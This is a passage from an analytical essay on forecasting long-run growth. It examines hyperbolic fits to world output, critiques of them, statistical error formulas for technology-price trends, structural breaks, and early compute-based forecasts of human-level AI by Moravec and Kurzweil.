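Roodman's preferred series for fitting has 36 points, 21 of them from before 1500. Maddison gives an income for only two of those 21, the years 1 and 1000. Roodman filled in most of the others by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption moves income in the wrong direction after at least one event, the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose afterward because fewer people shared the same land, but in the series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

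Written records make a few parts of the data much better supported. The French figures from 1280 onwards use wages and prices from sources such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral. In a database built for climate modelling, the estimated uncertainty of the world population figures is 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because researchers have largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

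The economist Brad De Long filled the gaps differently in a 1998 series that goes back a million years. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population growth was one percentage point higher for each extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long used this relation to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Maddison later published estimates for some of the same dates, in which income falls slightly between the years 1 and 1000 and then rises by a quarter by 1500. De Long's method instead puts most of the rise in the first thousand years.

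De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves out this adjustment because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series without the adjustment and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy.

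### The hyperbolic equation

A simple equation describes growth that speeds up with size:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is population or output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. Since the growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, the equation can also be written as

dy/dt = s × y^(1 + B)

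Dividing both sides by y^(1 + B) and integrating, from a starting value of y₀ at time zero, gives

1 ÷ y^B = 1 ÷ y₀^B − s × B × t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so if B is positive it reaches zero at a definite date. At that date y is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero, and noting that s × y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, gives a convenient rule:

years left = 1 ÷ (B × present growth rate)

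If B is 0.55 and the economy is growing by 3.5% a year, for example, 52 years are left.

Growth can accelerate without becoming infinite on any date. In a model that Ronald Lee published in 1988, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of population and technology, so both can grow faster and faster but always stay finite. A forecaster who uses the hyperbolic equation to predict a date for infinite growth is therefore relying on the exact form of the acceleration, which is much harder to establish from poor data than the acceleration itself.

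### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the equation to 2,000 years of world population data. They argued that a population's growth rate can depend on its size only if people affect one another. Two villages that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% when counted together, so simple exponential growth needs no contact between them. But if people copy one another's inventions, a larger population has more to copy. Their curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking.

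Population diverged from the curve long before that date. The table compares actual population with a hyperbola that has a B of 1, matches the 1960 population and goes to infinity on that date.

| Year | Hyperbola, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 27 | 7.6 |

In 1980, population still matched the forecast exactly, but it was already growing too slowly to stay on the forecast curve. The growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and fallen to 1.7% by 1980, when the curve required 2.2%. It has since fallen to about 1%.

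The cause was a fall in births. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Demographers call this shift to small families the demographic transition. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. The curve was based on the assumption that higher productivity would always lead to a larger population.

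### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the acceleration. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a world with more people to think of ideas should advance faster. Until about 1800, better technology mostly led to a larger population and not to higher incomes, because the population grew until incomes fell back to just above subsistence. The larger population then produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further.

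A simple version shows how this produces a hyperbola. Suppose land is fixed and the harvest equals A × √P, where A is the level of technology and P is population. If income per person always returns to subsistence, P is proportional to the square of A, so doubling A quadruples the population. Suppose also that every ten million people improve technology by 0.01% a year. A world of 10 million then grows by about 0.02% a year and a world of 100 million by about 0.2%. The growth rate is proportional to population, so B is 1.

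Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years, comparing the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. The result fits his mechanism, but the population estimates may not be independent of such theories, because some authors estimated ancient populations by reasoning about how populations behave.

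### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treats history as a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last, rather than one continuous acceleration. In this account, a new kind of economy starts as a tiny part of the old one and grows at its own constant rate. It has little effect on overall growth until it becomes a large share of the total, and then overall growth speeds up to match it.

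In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson modelled De Long's series, with newer estimates for the earliest dates, as a sum of four exponential curves. Their doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He identifies the first, second and fourth curves with hunting, farming and industry, and suspects that the third only smooths the change from farming to industry. The four-curve model's average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

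The better fit is less impressive than it looks, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a hyperbola. The fit to the hunting era also depends on very little evidence. One of Hanson's two early population figures is an estimate of half a million people from a 1984 paper. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for land area and population density and got 9.65 million, and the paper's author agreed that there was probably a mistake.

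Hanson's preferred model blends three modes more gradually, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. Each new mode grows about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. To date the jump, Hanson assumed that industry would multiply output by about as much as hunting or farming had. This assumption gave dates of 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. A model that sums four exponentials gave 1963, 2032 or 2066. It gave 2162 if industry lasts for as many doublings as the growth in animal brain size did before humans appeared.

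In Hanson's preferred model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, and the growth rate at that point should be halfway between those of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. World output grew by about 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2019, so the slow growth of recent decades is a problem for this model as well as for the hyperbola.

### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman wanted to keep the hyperbolic equation but allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. His paper dates from 2020 and went online at arXiv in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. In simplified form, his model is

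growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where δ allows for a constant rate of loss, such as knowledge that people forget. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one changes the level from which later growth proceeds. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. Earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated the distance of each point from it as a separate error, which ignores these knock-on effects. Roodman's method also copes with uneven gaps between data points, which range from 5,000 years at the start of his series to nine at the end.

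Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a tenfold increase in output multiplies the growth rate by about 3.5. The model's median date of explosion is 2047, and Roodman puts the uncertainty in that median at plus or minus 16 years. His best estimates imply that 90% of possible histories starting from 2019 explode between about 2039 and 2059. Under the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

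That last figure measures only how rarely random shocks would stop the explosion if the equation were exactly right. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that the equation no longer applies, and who expects ordinary growth in that case, should put the chance of no explosion close to 10%. And when Roodman instead started the series a million years ago and used yearly figures after 1950, the model gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off.

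The date is fairly stable when the data change:

| Data used | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient output cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient output multiplied by up to 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly points after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
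| From 1 million BCE, yearly points after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Changing all the ancient figures in the same direction moves the date by only three or four years, while using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves it by 19 to 26 years. The date therefore depends more on how the model handles the last 70 years than on the size of ancient economies. Roodman prefers the ten-yearly figures because yearly ones contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, which could bias B downward.

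Roodman also tested how well the model predicts later output from earlier data. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile in similar tests, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier growth. The results since 1990 have all been low. If the shocks were independent, high and low results should be mixed, but a formal test rejects independence. The industrial revolution and the slower growth since therefore both look like more than chance variation around an unchanging curve.

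These failures are compatible with the model partly because it allows very large shocks. Roodman tied the size of the shocks to the level of output in a way that kept the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random history has been. At 2019's level of output, his estimates imply a typical shock to yearly growth of about ten percentage points. The model predicted growth of about 7% in 2020, so the pandemic year was within the model's normal range even though the world economy shrank.

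### What an infinite economy could mean

Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman does not expect it to, so he looks for the assumption that fails as the curve steepens. One candidate is the equation's treatment of time, in which inventions spread around the world instantly, in infinitely small steps. Real inventions take time to spread, so growth would come in finite steps and output would stay finite, though it could still become enormous.

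He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology and produces one unit of output. Output is reinvested so that each input grows by the amount produced, which doubles every input after one generation. Twice as much labour, capital and education doubles output, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation each input grows from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. In the generation after that, output reaches 1,764. Output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49, but it never becomes infinite.

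The standard growth models of economics do not produce this acceleration because they assume that technology and labour grow at constant rates, whatever happens to output. Robert Solow, who developed the best known of them in the 1950s, did not explain what causes technical progress. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth because economists build it into the assumptions. When output can affect every input, steady growth almost never occurs.

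Natural resources are another missing factor. Roodman ran a simulation in which production uses up resources faster than nature replaces them. Output rose explosively and then collapsed almost to nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, since the simulated people never change their behaviour as resources run out. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could shoot up or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible route to explosive growth.

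This conclusion is reasonable but much weaker than the forecast. If the same equation can represent a boom or a collapse depending on which missing factor one adds, it is little help in predicting which will happen, and the 2047 date has no clear meaning for either.

### Can early data distinguish a curve from a step?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the evidence for a long hyperbolic trend is very weak. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological data he examined, such as radiocarbon dates, mostly did not show the expected pattern. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a trend that began with farming.

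A plausible error in the population estimate for the year 1 would remove the earlier acceleration. In Roodman's series, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.064% a year from then to 1500. If the world had 252 million people in the year 1 instead of 168 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and growth slows slightly. The higher figure is 50% above Roodman's, well within the 75% uncertainty for that date.

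Popular accounts have claimed far more than such data can support. Roodman's own figures do not support the claim in Slate Star Codex's *1960* that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist could have extended the trend and predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. With his value of B and the growth of the previous thousand years, a Roman in the year 1 would have predicted infinite growth in about 1440, and a scholar in the year 1000 in about 5250. Errors of this size in the distant past are hard to see on a chart with logarithmic axes and time counted down to 2047.

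A comment on Garfinkel's post accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but still defends continuous acceleration. It argues that the much better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, a pattern that a few abrupt steps fit badly. A model with a series of steps also needs more adjustable parameters. And the supposed steps come at different times in different datasets, as one would expect if people were fitting steps to random fluctuations. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

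In a comment on the same post, Roodman gave a different reply, arguing that Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1), whereas any B above zero leads to infinity at some date, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is well above zero. The mathematics is correct, but the reply does not answer Garfinkel's main point. Roodman's statistical test compares acceleration with a constant growth rate, which nobody in the dispute defends. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to a single lasting jump in growth would also produce a positive B.

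I doubt that growth sped up in a single sudden step, because the evidence since 1500 shows growth rates rising from one period to the next until the mid-twentieth century. But that gradual rise could still be one long transition from slow to fast growth, after which growth would stop accelerating. Ruling this out would require data showing that growth was already accelerating before 1500, and the data from that period are not good enough to show this.

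### Steady growth since the nineteenth century

The best data cover the last century and a half, and they are the hardest to reconcile with the hyperbola. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy, with no sign of speeding up. In the United States, its growth has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. Growth in world output sped up for longer, partly because population was growing and poorer countries were catching up, but it has been slower since the early 1970s than in the two decades before.

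This slowdown has little effect on the forecast from Roodman's model, because the model predicts growth from the level of output and not from the recent growth rate. Output in 2019 was far higher than ever before, so the model predicted growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. Under the rule for the years left, with a B of 0.55, growth of 7% leaves about 26 years and puts the explosion in the mid-2040s. The actual 3.5% leaves about 52 years, until around 2071. If growth slowed to 2%, the date would be about 2110.

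These later dates may not be better forecasts. If recent decades have been unusually slow by chance, growth could return to the old curve, and a forecaster who started from the recent rate would be too pessimistic. But the predicted date has moved later as more data has been added. When Roodman stopped his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, which was 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, which was still 28 years away.

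Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the demographic transition can explain why the long acceleration in growth gave way to steady growth. For most of history, higher output increased the stocks of labour, capital and technology, and each of these raised output further. Then families became smaller as they became richer. Higher output still paid for more machines and research, but it no longer led to more people, which ended the feedback loop that Kremer described.

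Roodman is less sure that steady growth is the natural state of a modern economy. He finds the economist Charles Jones's explanation the most sensible, which is that steady population growth causes it. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. The country may have made up for this by putting a rising share of its people into research, which would fit the finding by Bloom and colleagues that steady progress has taken ever more researchers. That share cannot rise forever, which suggests that growth will slow in the long run unless something other than people starts doing the research.

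Davidson concludes that sufficiently advanced AI could plausibly bring growth of more than 30% a year by 2100. If machines could do the work of researchers, higher output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and more output. The same feedback loop once worked through population growth, but it would probably run faster with computers, since building a computer takes much less time than raising a child to adulthood.

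The long record is therefore more useful for judging what could follow from such machines than for predicting when they will arrive. The date of 2047 from Roodman's curve depends on the assumption that the loop has been running all along. If the loop stopped with the demographic transition and only advanced AI can restart it, a forecaster first needs another method to estimate when that AI will arrive.

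## How much accuracy is lost when a record is short?

Reconstructions of world output go back twelve thousand years, while Nordhaus's computing series starts in 1850 and has good data only from about 1945. A longer record should make a trend easier to estimate, but how much it helps depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking, how steady the series is and whether the trend has changed.

### Moore's law as a random walk

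Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the price of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the price changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log price next year = log price this year + drift + shock

The volatility is the typical size of a shock. Transistor prices, for example, had a downward drift of 0.50 a year and a volatility of 0.24, so the price fell by 39% in a typical year. A typical shock left it about a quarter higher or lower than the drift alone would have.

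Forecasters had usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price and treated each departure from it as temporary. If a factory fire raises prices by 10% this year, that method puts next year's forecast back on the line, whereas a random walk model starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that random walk forecasts are more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

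To forecast t years ahead, they take the average of the last m yearly changes, multiply it by t and add the result to the current log price. The average squared error, in units of volatility squared, is

(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (t + t² ÷ m)

The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks. When shocks are independent, their variances add, so the sum of t years of shocks has t times the variance of one year's shock. A longer record can't reduce this part of the error.

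The t² ÷ m term comes from misjudging the drift. The average of m changes has a variance of 1 ÷ m, and multiplying that average by t multiplies its variance by t². The factor in front of the brackets is there because forecasters also have to estimate the volatility, which can look much too small in a very short record.

The table works this out for forecasts 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

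| Yearly changes in the record (m) | Future shocks (t) | Misjudged drift (t² ÷ m) | Factor in front | Typical error, in volatilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 2.00 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.12 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 20 | 6.7 | 1.04 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 1.01 | 4.7 |
| No limit | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.5 |

Lengthening a record from 5 changes to 60 cuts the typical error by more than 60%, but extending it to 200 cuts the error by only another 10%. If the trend is stable, a forecaster looking 20 years ahead gains little from a record of more than 60 changes.

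A longer record improves distant forecasts more than near ones. Misjudged drift accounts for half of the squared error when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back, and it is the larger part beyond that. For a forecast 100 years ahead, having 200 yearly changes instead of 60 reduces the typical error by about a quarter.

The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel out. Two accurate figures 200 years apart therefore give as good an estimate of the drift as 200 years of annual data. This helps with reconstructed history, which has many gaps, but it also makes the estimate depend entirely on the first and last figures. If the figure for world output in the year 1 is a third too low, estimated growth over the next thousand years is too high by 0.04 percentage points a year, as much as Roodman's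 whole estimate for that millennium. By contrast, a threefold error in the first of 38 yearly transistor prices would change the estimated drift of 0.50 by only 0.03.

### Thousands of hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts of already known outcomes made using only earlier data. They started with 66 price records and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. These included transistors, solar modules, chemicals, beer and milk. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 data points.

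"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" calculated the drift from the five yearly changes in each run of six consecutive years, then forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. The paper divided each error by the estimated volatility so that errors for products as different as milk and transistors could be combined.

The errors grew with the forecasting period much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks add up more often than they cancel out. Assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the following year fits the errors well. For a forecast 20 years ahead from 60 yearly changes, this carry-over raises the typical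 error from 5.3 to 7.2 volatilities.

However, Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% carry-over to match the size of the errors. The weighted average of their estimates from individual records was only 25%. The records are too short for reliable estimates, so the gap may mean little, but it could also mean that some of the extra error comes from changes in the drift itself.

When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of yearly price changes from 4 to 16, forecast errors fell roughly as the formula predicts for a stable trend. Prices from 15 years earlier were therefore still useful for the technologies they studied. Fewer than a third of those technologies had enough data to test longer records.

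At the longest horizons, prices tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Other tests have found the opposite bias. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both expert judgement and trend extrapolation tended to predict smaller cost reductions than occurred.

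The hindcasts probably make forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, and so left out nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil, whose price showed no clear trend. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to leave out.

The other reason is that 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and the chemical data come from a book published in 1972. Those records stop just before the oil shock of 1973, which raised the cost of raw materials for many chemicals. The results barely changed when Farmer and Lafond removed half of the technologies at random, but that test can't show how well the method would have worked during the oil shock.

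### Time or cumulative production?

The generalised form of Moore's law predicts that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, while Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, predicts a constant percentage fall each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and four other laws on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

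A law that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but made large, inconsistent errors in the hindcasts, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This problem is common with short records, because a formula with more adjustable numbers can fit random fluctuations that will not recur.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every three years, then costs fall by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year, and both laws describe the data equally well. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that the equivalence holds closely for the technologies in their database.

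*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended Farmer and Lafond's method to Wright's law, using data on 51 products and technologies. Wright's law predicted about as well as Moore's law, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law far better.

According to their version of the error formula, if Wright's law is correct, its forecasts are more accurate when past growth in production has fluctuated a lot, because the fluctuations show how costs respond to production. A few years in which production stalled would therefore do more to distinguish the two laws than another 20 years of smooth growth.

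The choice between the laws matters most for policy. A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is assuming that something like Wright's law holds, because under Moore's law prices would fall just as fast without the extra production that the subsidy causes.

### Economic growth over 50 and 100 years

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, studied long-run growth using data on output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They filtered out fluctuations lasting less than about 14 years, which reduces a 118-year record to 17 numbers. Annual data contain many more observations, but the short-term movements they add are little help in forecasting growth over the next century.

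For the United States, a 67% prediction interval for average growth in output per person is 0.6% to 2.7% a year over 50 years and 0.7% to 2.6% over 100 years. The true figure should fall outside such an interval a third of the time. Growth at the low end of the 100-year interval would make Americans twice as rich in a century as they are today, and growth at the high end would make them 13 times as rich.

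Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) found a similar result for the world in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*. Their median forecast for growth in output per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They compared expert forecasts with a statistical method and found that both implied considerably more uncertainty than studies of climate change had assumed.

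The intervals are wide partly because Müller and colleagues allow the trend to shift over time, whereas Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes a constant drift. More than a century of data contained almost no information about the size of these shifts, so the model's estimate was nearly the same as the economists' starting assumption. When the economists assumed larger shifts, the forecast range widened and the median forecast fell.

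Forecasts for the United States have changed a good deal, even though its growth is often described as steady. Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts* describes good news about long-run growth from 1955 to 1970, bad news from 1970 to 1985 that roughly cancelled it out, little net change from 1985 to 2000, and more bad news after that.

Few long-run forecasts are old enough to check. Müller and colleagues made hindcasts from 1977 for the next 20 to 40 years and measured how each country did relative to the common global trend. About half of the results fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted range, so the forecasts were too optimistic. Hindcasts starting in 1987 and 1997 were reasonably accurate.

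Lunsford and West (2023) constructed forecasts up to 50 years ahead for 23 mostly developed countries, using data that mostly start in the 1870s. Their first forecasts start between 1918 and 1939, which leaves about a century for testing, enough for only two non-overlapping 50-year forecasts per country. Because the countries went through many of the same wars and booms, these 46 forecasts provide far fewer than 46 independent tests.

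### Errors in years of progress

We can compare forecast errors for computing and output by converting them into years of progress. The error in years is the error in the logarithm divided by the drift, which is the logarithm's usual change per year. If a forecast misses the logarithm of a price by 1.0 and the drift is 0.5 a year, the forecast is off by two years' progress.

The table gives the typical error of forecasts 20 years ahead. The figures are illustrative and assume a stable trend and no autocorrelation. The volatilities for the three prices come from complete records, so the factor in front of the brackets drops out.

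| Series | Drift | Volatility | Error with 5 yearly changes | With 60 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor price | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.8 years | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Solar module price | 0.10 | 0.15 | 15 years | 7.7 years | 7.0 years |
| US milk price | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 years | 5.2 years | 4.7 years |
| US output per person | 0.019 | 0.06 | 32 years | 16 years | 15 years |

The drift for output is the average growth rate of output per person in the rich OECD countries from 1900 to 2017, when it rose from $4,600 to $41,500. The volatility is the value that makes the formula reproduce Müller and colleagues' 50-year interval for the United States.

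With a record of 60 yearly changes, a typical forecast of the transistor price is wrong by a factor of 3.5, which is two and a half years of normal change. A typical forecast of output is wrong by only about 36%, but output normally takes 16 years to change that much. On these figures, a forecaster with five yearly changes in transistor prices could predict when the price will reach a given level more accurately than a forecaster with 200 yearly changes in output could do the same for output.

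This comparison makes output look somewhat worse than it should, because output's volatility of 0.06 includes the effect of shifts in the trend and the transistor figure does not. If output's volatility were only 0.02, its errors would be a third as large, and the typical error with 60 yearly changes would be 5.4 years, still about twice the error for transistors. Autocorrelation as strong as Farmer and Lafond's would raise the transistor error from 2.5 to 3.4 years.

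Fast-moving series don't always have such an advantage, because they also tend to be more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For forecasts 20 years ahead from 60 yearly changes, this implies a typical error of about nine years at a rate of 0.02, five years at 0.10 and four years at 0.50. Most of the advantage therefore comes from avoiding very slow series. Transistors are also unusually steady for a technology that improves so fast.

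### When the trend changes

All of these calculations leave out structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their technologies had breaks, but argue that these were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts, and that their measured errors already include the effect of any breaks in the data. Their argument is reasonable for forecasts of a decade or two, but records this short contain little evidence about breaks that happen once a century. Farmer and Lafond also suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of about 50 years or less, because computing has accelerated over longer periods.

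After a break in the trend, older data can make a forecast much worse. Computing improved by about 3% a year before the Second World War and 57% a year afterwards. A forecaster in 1965 who averaged growth since 1850 would have estimated a drift of 0.10 instead of 0.45, and their forecast for 1985 would have been too low by 15 years of progress. If computing was about as volatile as transistor prices, a forecaster who discarded more than four-fifths of the record and used only the 20 years since the war would typically have been off by about three years.

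Ancient economic data have the same weakness. If richer families now have fewer children, data from the time when better harvests led to larger populations may describe a process that no longer exists. A thousand more years of such data would give a more precise estimate of the drift in a farming economy, which may differ from the drift today.

The opposite danger is that a short record may contain no break at all. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) reports that the number of transistors per square millimetre on leading chips doubled every 17 months from 1959, but only every 33 months from 1973. A forecaster who extended the first trend for 20 years from 1973 would have predicted 14 doublings, when there were only about seven. The predicted density would have been more than a hundred times too high, and at the slower rate chips would have needed nearly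 39 years to reach it. Air travel also grew steadily from 1950 to 1970, with equally little sign of the slowdown that followed.

Burg and Ausubel do not think the two-trend description fits well, since chip density has been above the fitted line in every year since 1999. They prefer to describe the record as six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. If that is right, a forecaster with five or six years of data could easily have seen only a surge or only a pause. The number of breaks in the record also depends on whether one counts these waves or only the larger changes.

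Even if we count only large changes, we can't estimate their frequency well. The table applies the Poisson model. The three changes in world output are the spread of farming, the industrial revolution and the end of the long acceleration in the twentieth century. The one change in computing is the jump around 1944.

| Record | Changes | Chance of another within 20 years | 95% confidence interval |
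|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| World output since 1750 | 2 | 14% | 2% to 41% |
| Computing, 1850–2006 | 1 | 12% | 0.3% to 51% |

The interval for the whole history of output is narrow only because the model assumes that breaks were as likely in ancient times as they are now. Two of the three breaks happened in the last 270 years, which makes that assumption hard to believe. Starting the record in 1750 also biases the estimate upward, because a known change came soon after. Hanson and Roodman also disagree about whether the industrial revolution was a break at all, since Hanson divides growth into separate modes and Roodman fits a continuous curve.

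Uncertainty about whether the trend will break can matter more than the length of the record. For the forecaster with 60 yearly changes in transistor prices, the typical error was 2.5 years of progress before allowing for a break. If a break would halve the rate of improvement and is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, a 12% chance of one raises the typical error to 3.2 years, and a 51% chance raises it to 4.8. Extending the record to 200 yearly changes would reduce the 2.5-year error by only about three months.

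So the case for using only recent data is strong for estimating the current drift, provided that at least a few decades have passed since the last break. It is much weaker for setting the width of the forecast range, because 40 years of data without a break give little reason to assume that the next 40 will have none. Older records help here, even if their growth rates are out of date, because they show how large breaks can be. The drift in computing rose about 15-fold around 1944, and the drift in chip density fell by roughly half in 1973.

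## Do different proxies give the same date for the same event?

Forecasters have used almost every kind of proxy to predict when AI will match human ability, so these forecasts are a good test of whether the proxies agree. The oldest ones use computing power and set the threshold at an estimate of the brain's.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus used for early computers, based his threshold on the retina, because robot vision programs did similar work. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the retina checks a million points for edges and motion about ten times a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

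1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the whole brain.

This result depends on scaling by size. By the paper's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have given a threshold a hundred times lower. Moravec chose size because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He also checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess with about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power. He thought Kasparov could plausibly use a thirtieth of his brainpower on chess, but nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been hard to rule out.

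Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. The table follows the account by Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| When he made the forecast | Threshold, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
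| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

(His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* was more optimistic than he later remembered, since it suggested that the gap could close in ten years.)

The threshold rose a hundredfold, but the price of the machine fell more than a millionfold. The date therefore moved mainly because Moravec stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Yet in the same paper he explained that a factory could train a program on a supercomputer and copy it into many robots, which is a good reason to spend the money. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on computing for this kind of training and research.

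### Kurzweil and Legg

Kurzweil set a higher threshold of 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, says that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges take it for a person. In a talk quoted in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he says he first arrived at that date in 1999 from data on the price-performance of computing.

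Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not be enough, but thought that brain research was advancing exponentially and would supply the software in time. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) notes that he never calculated how many years the software would take.

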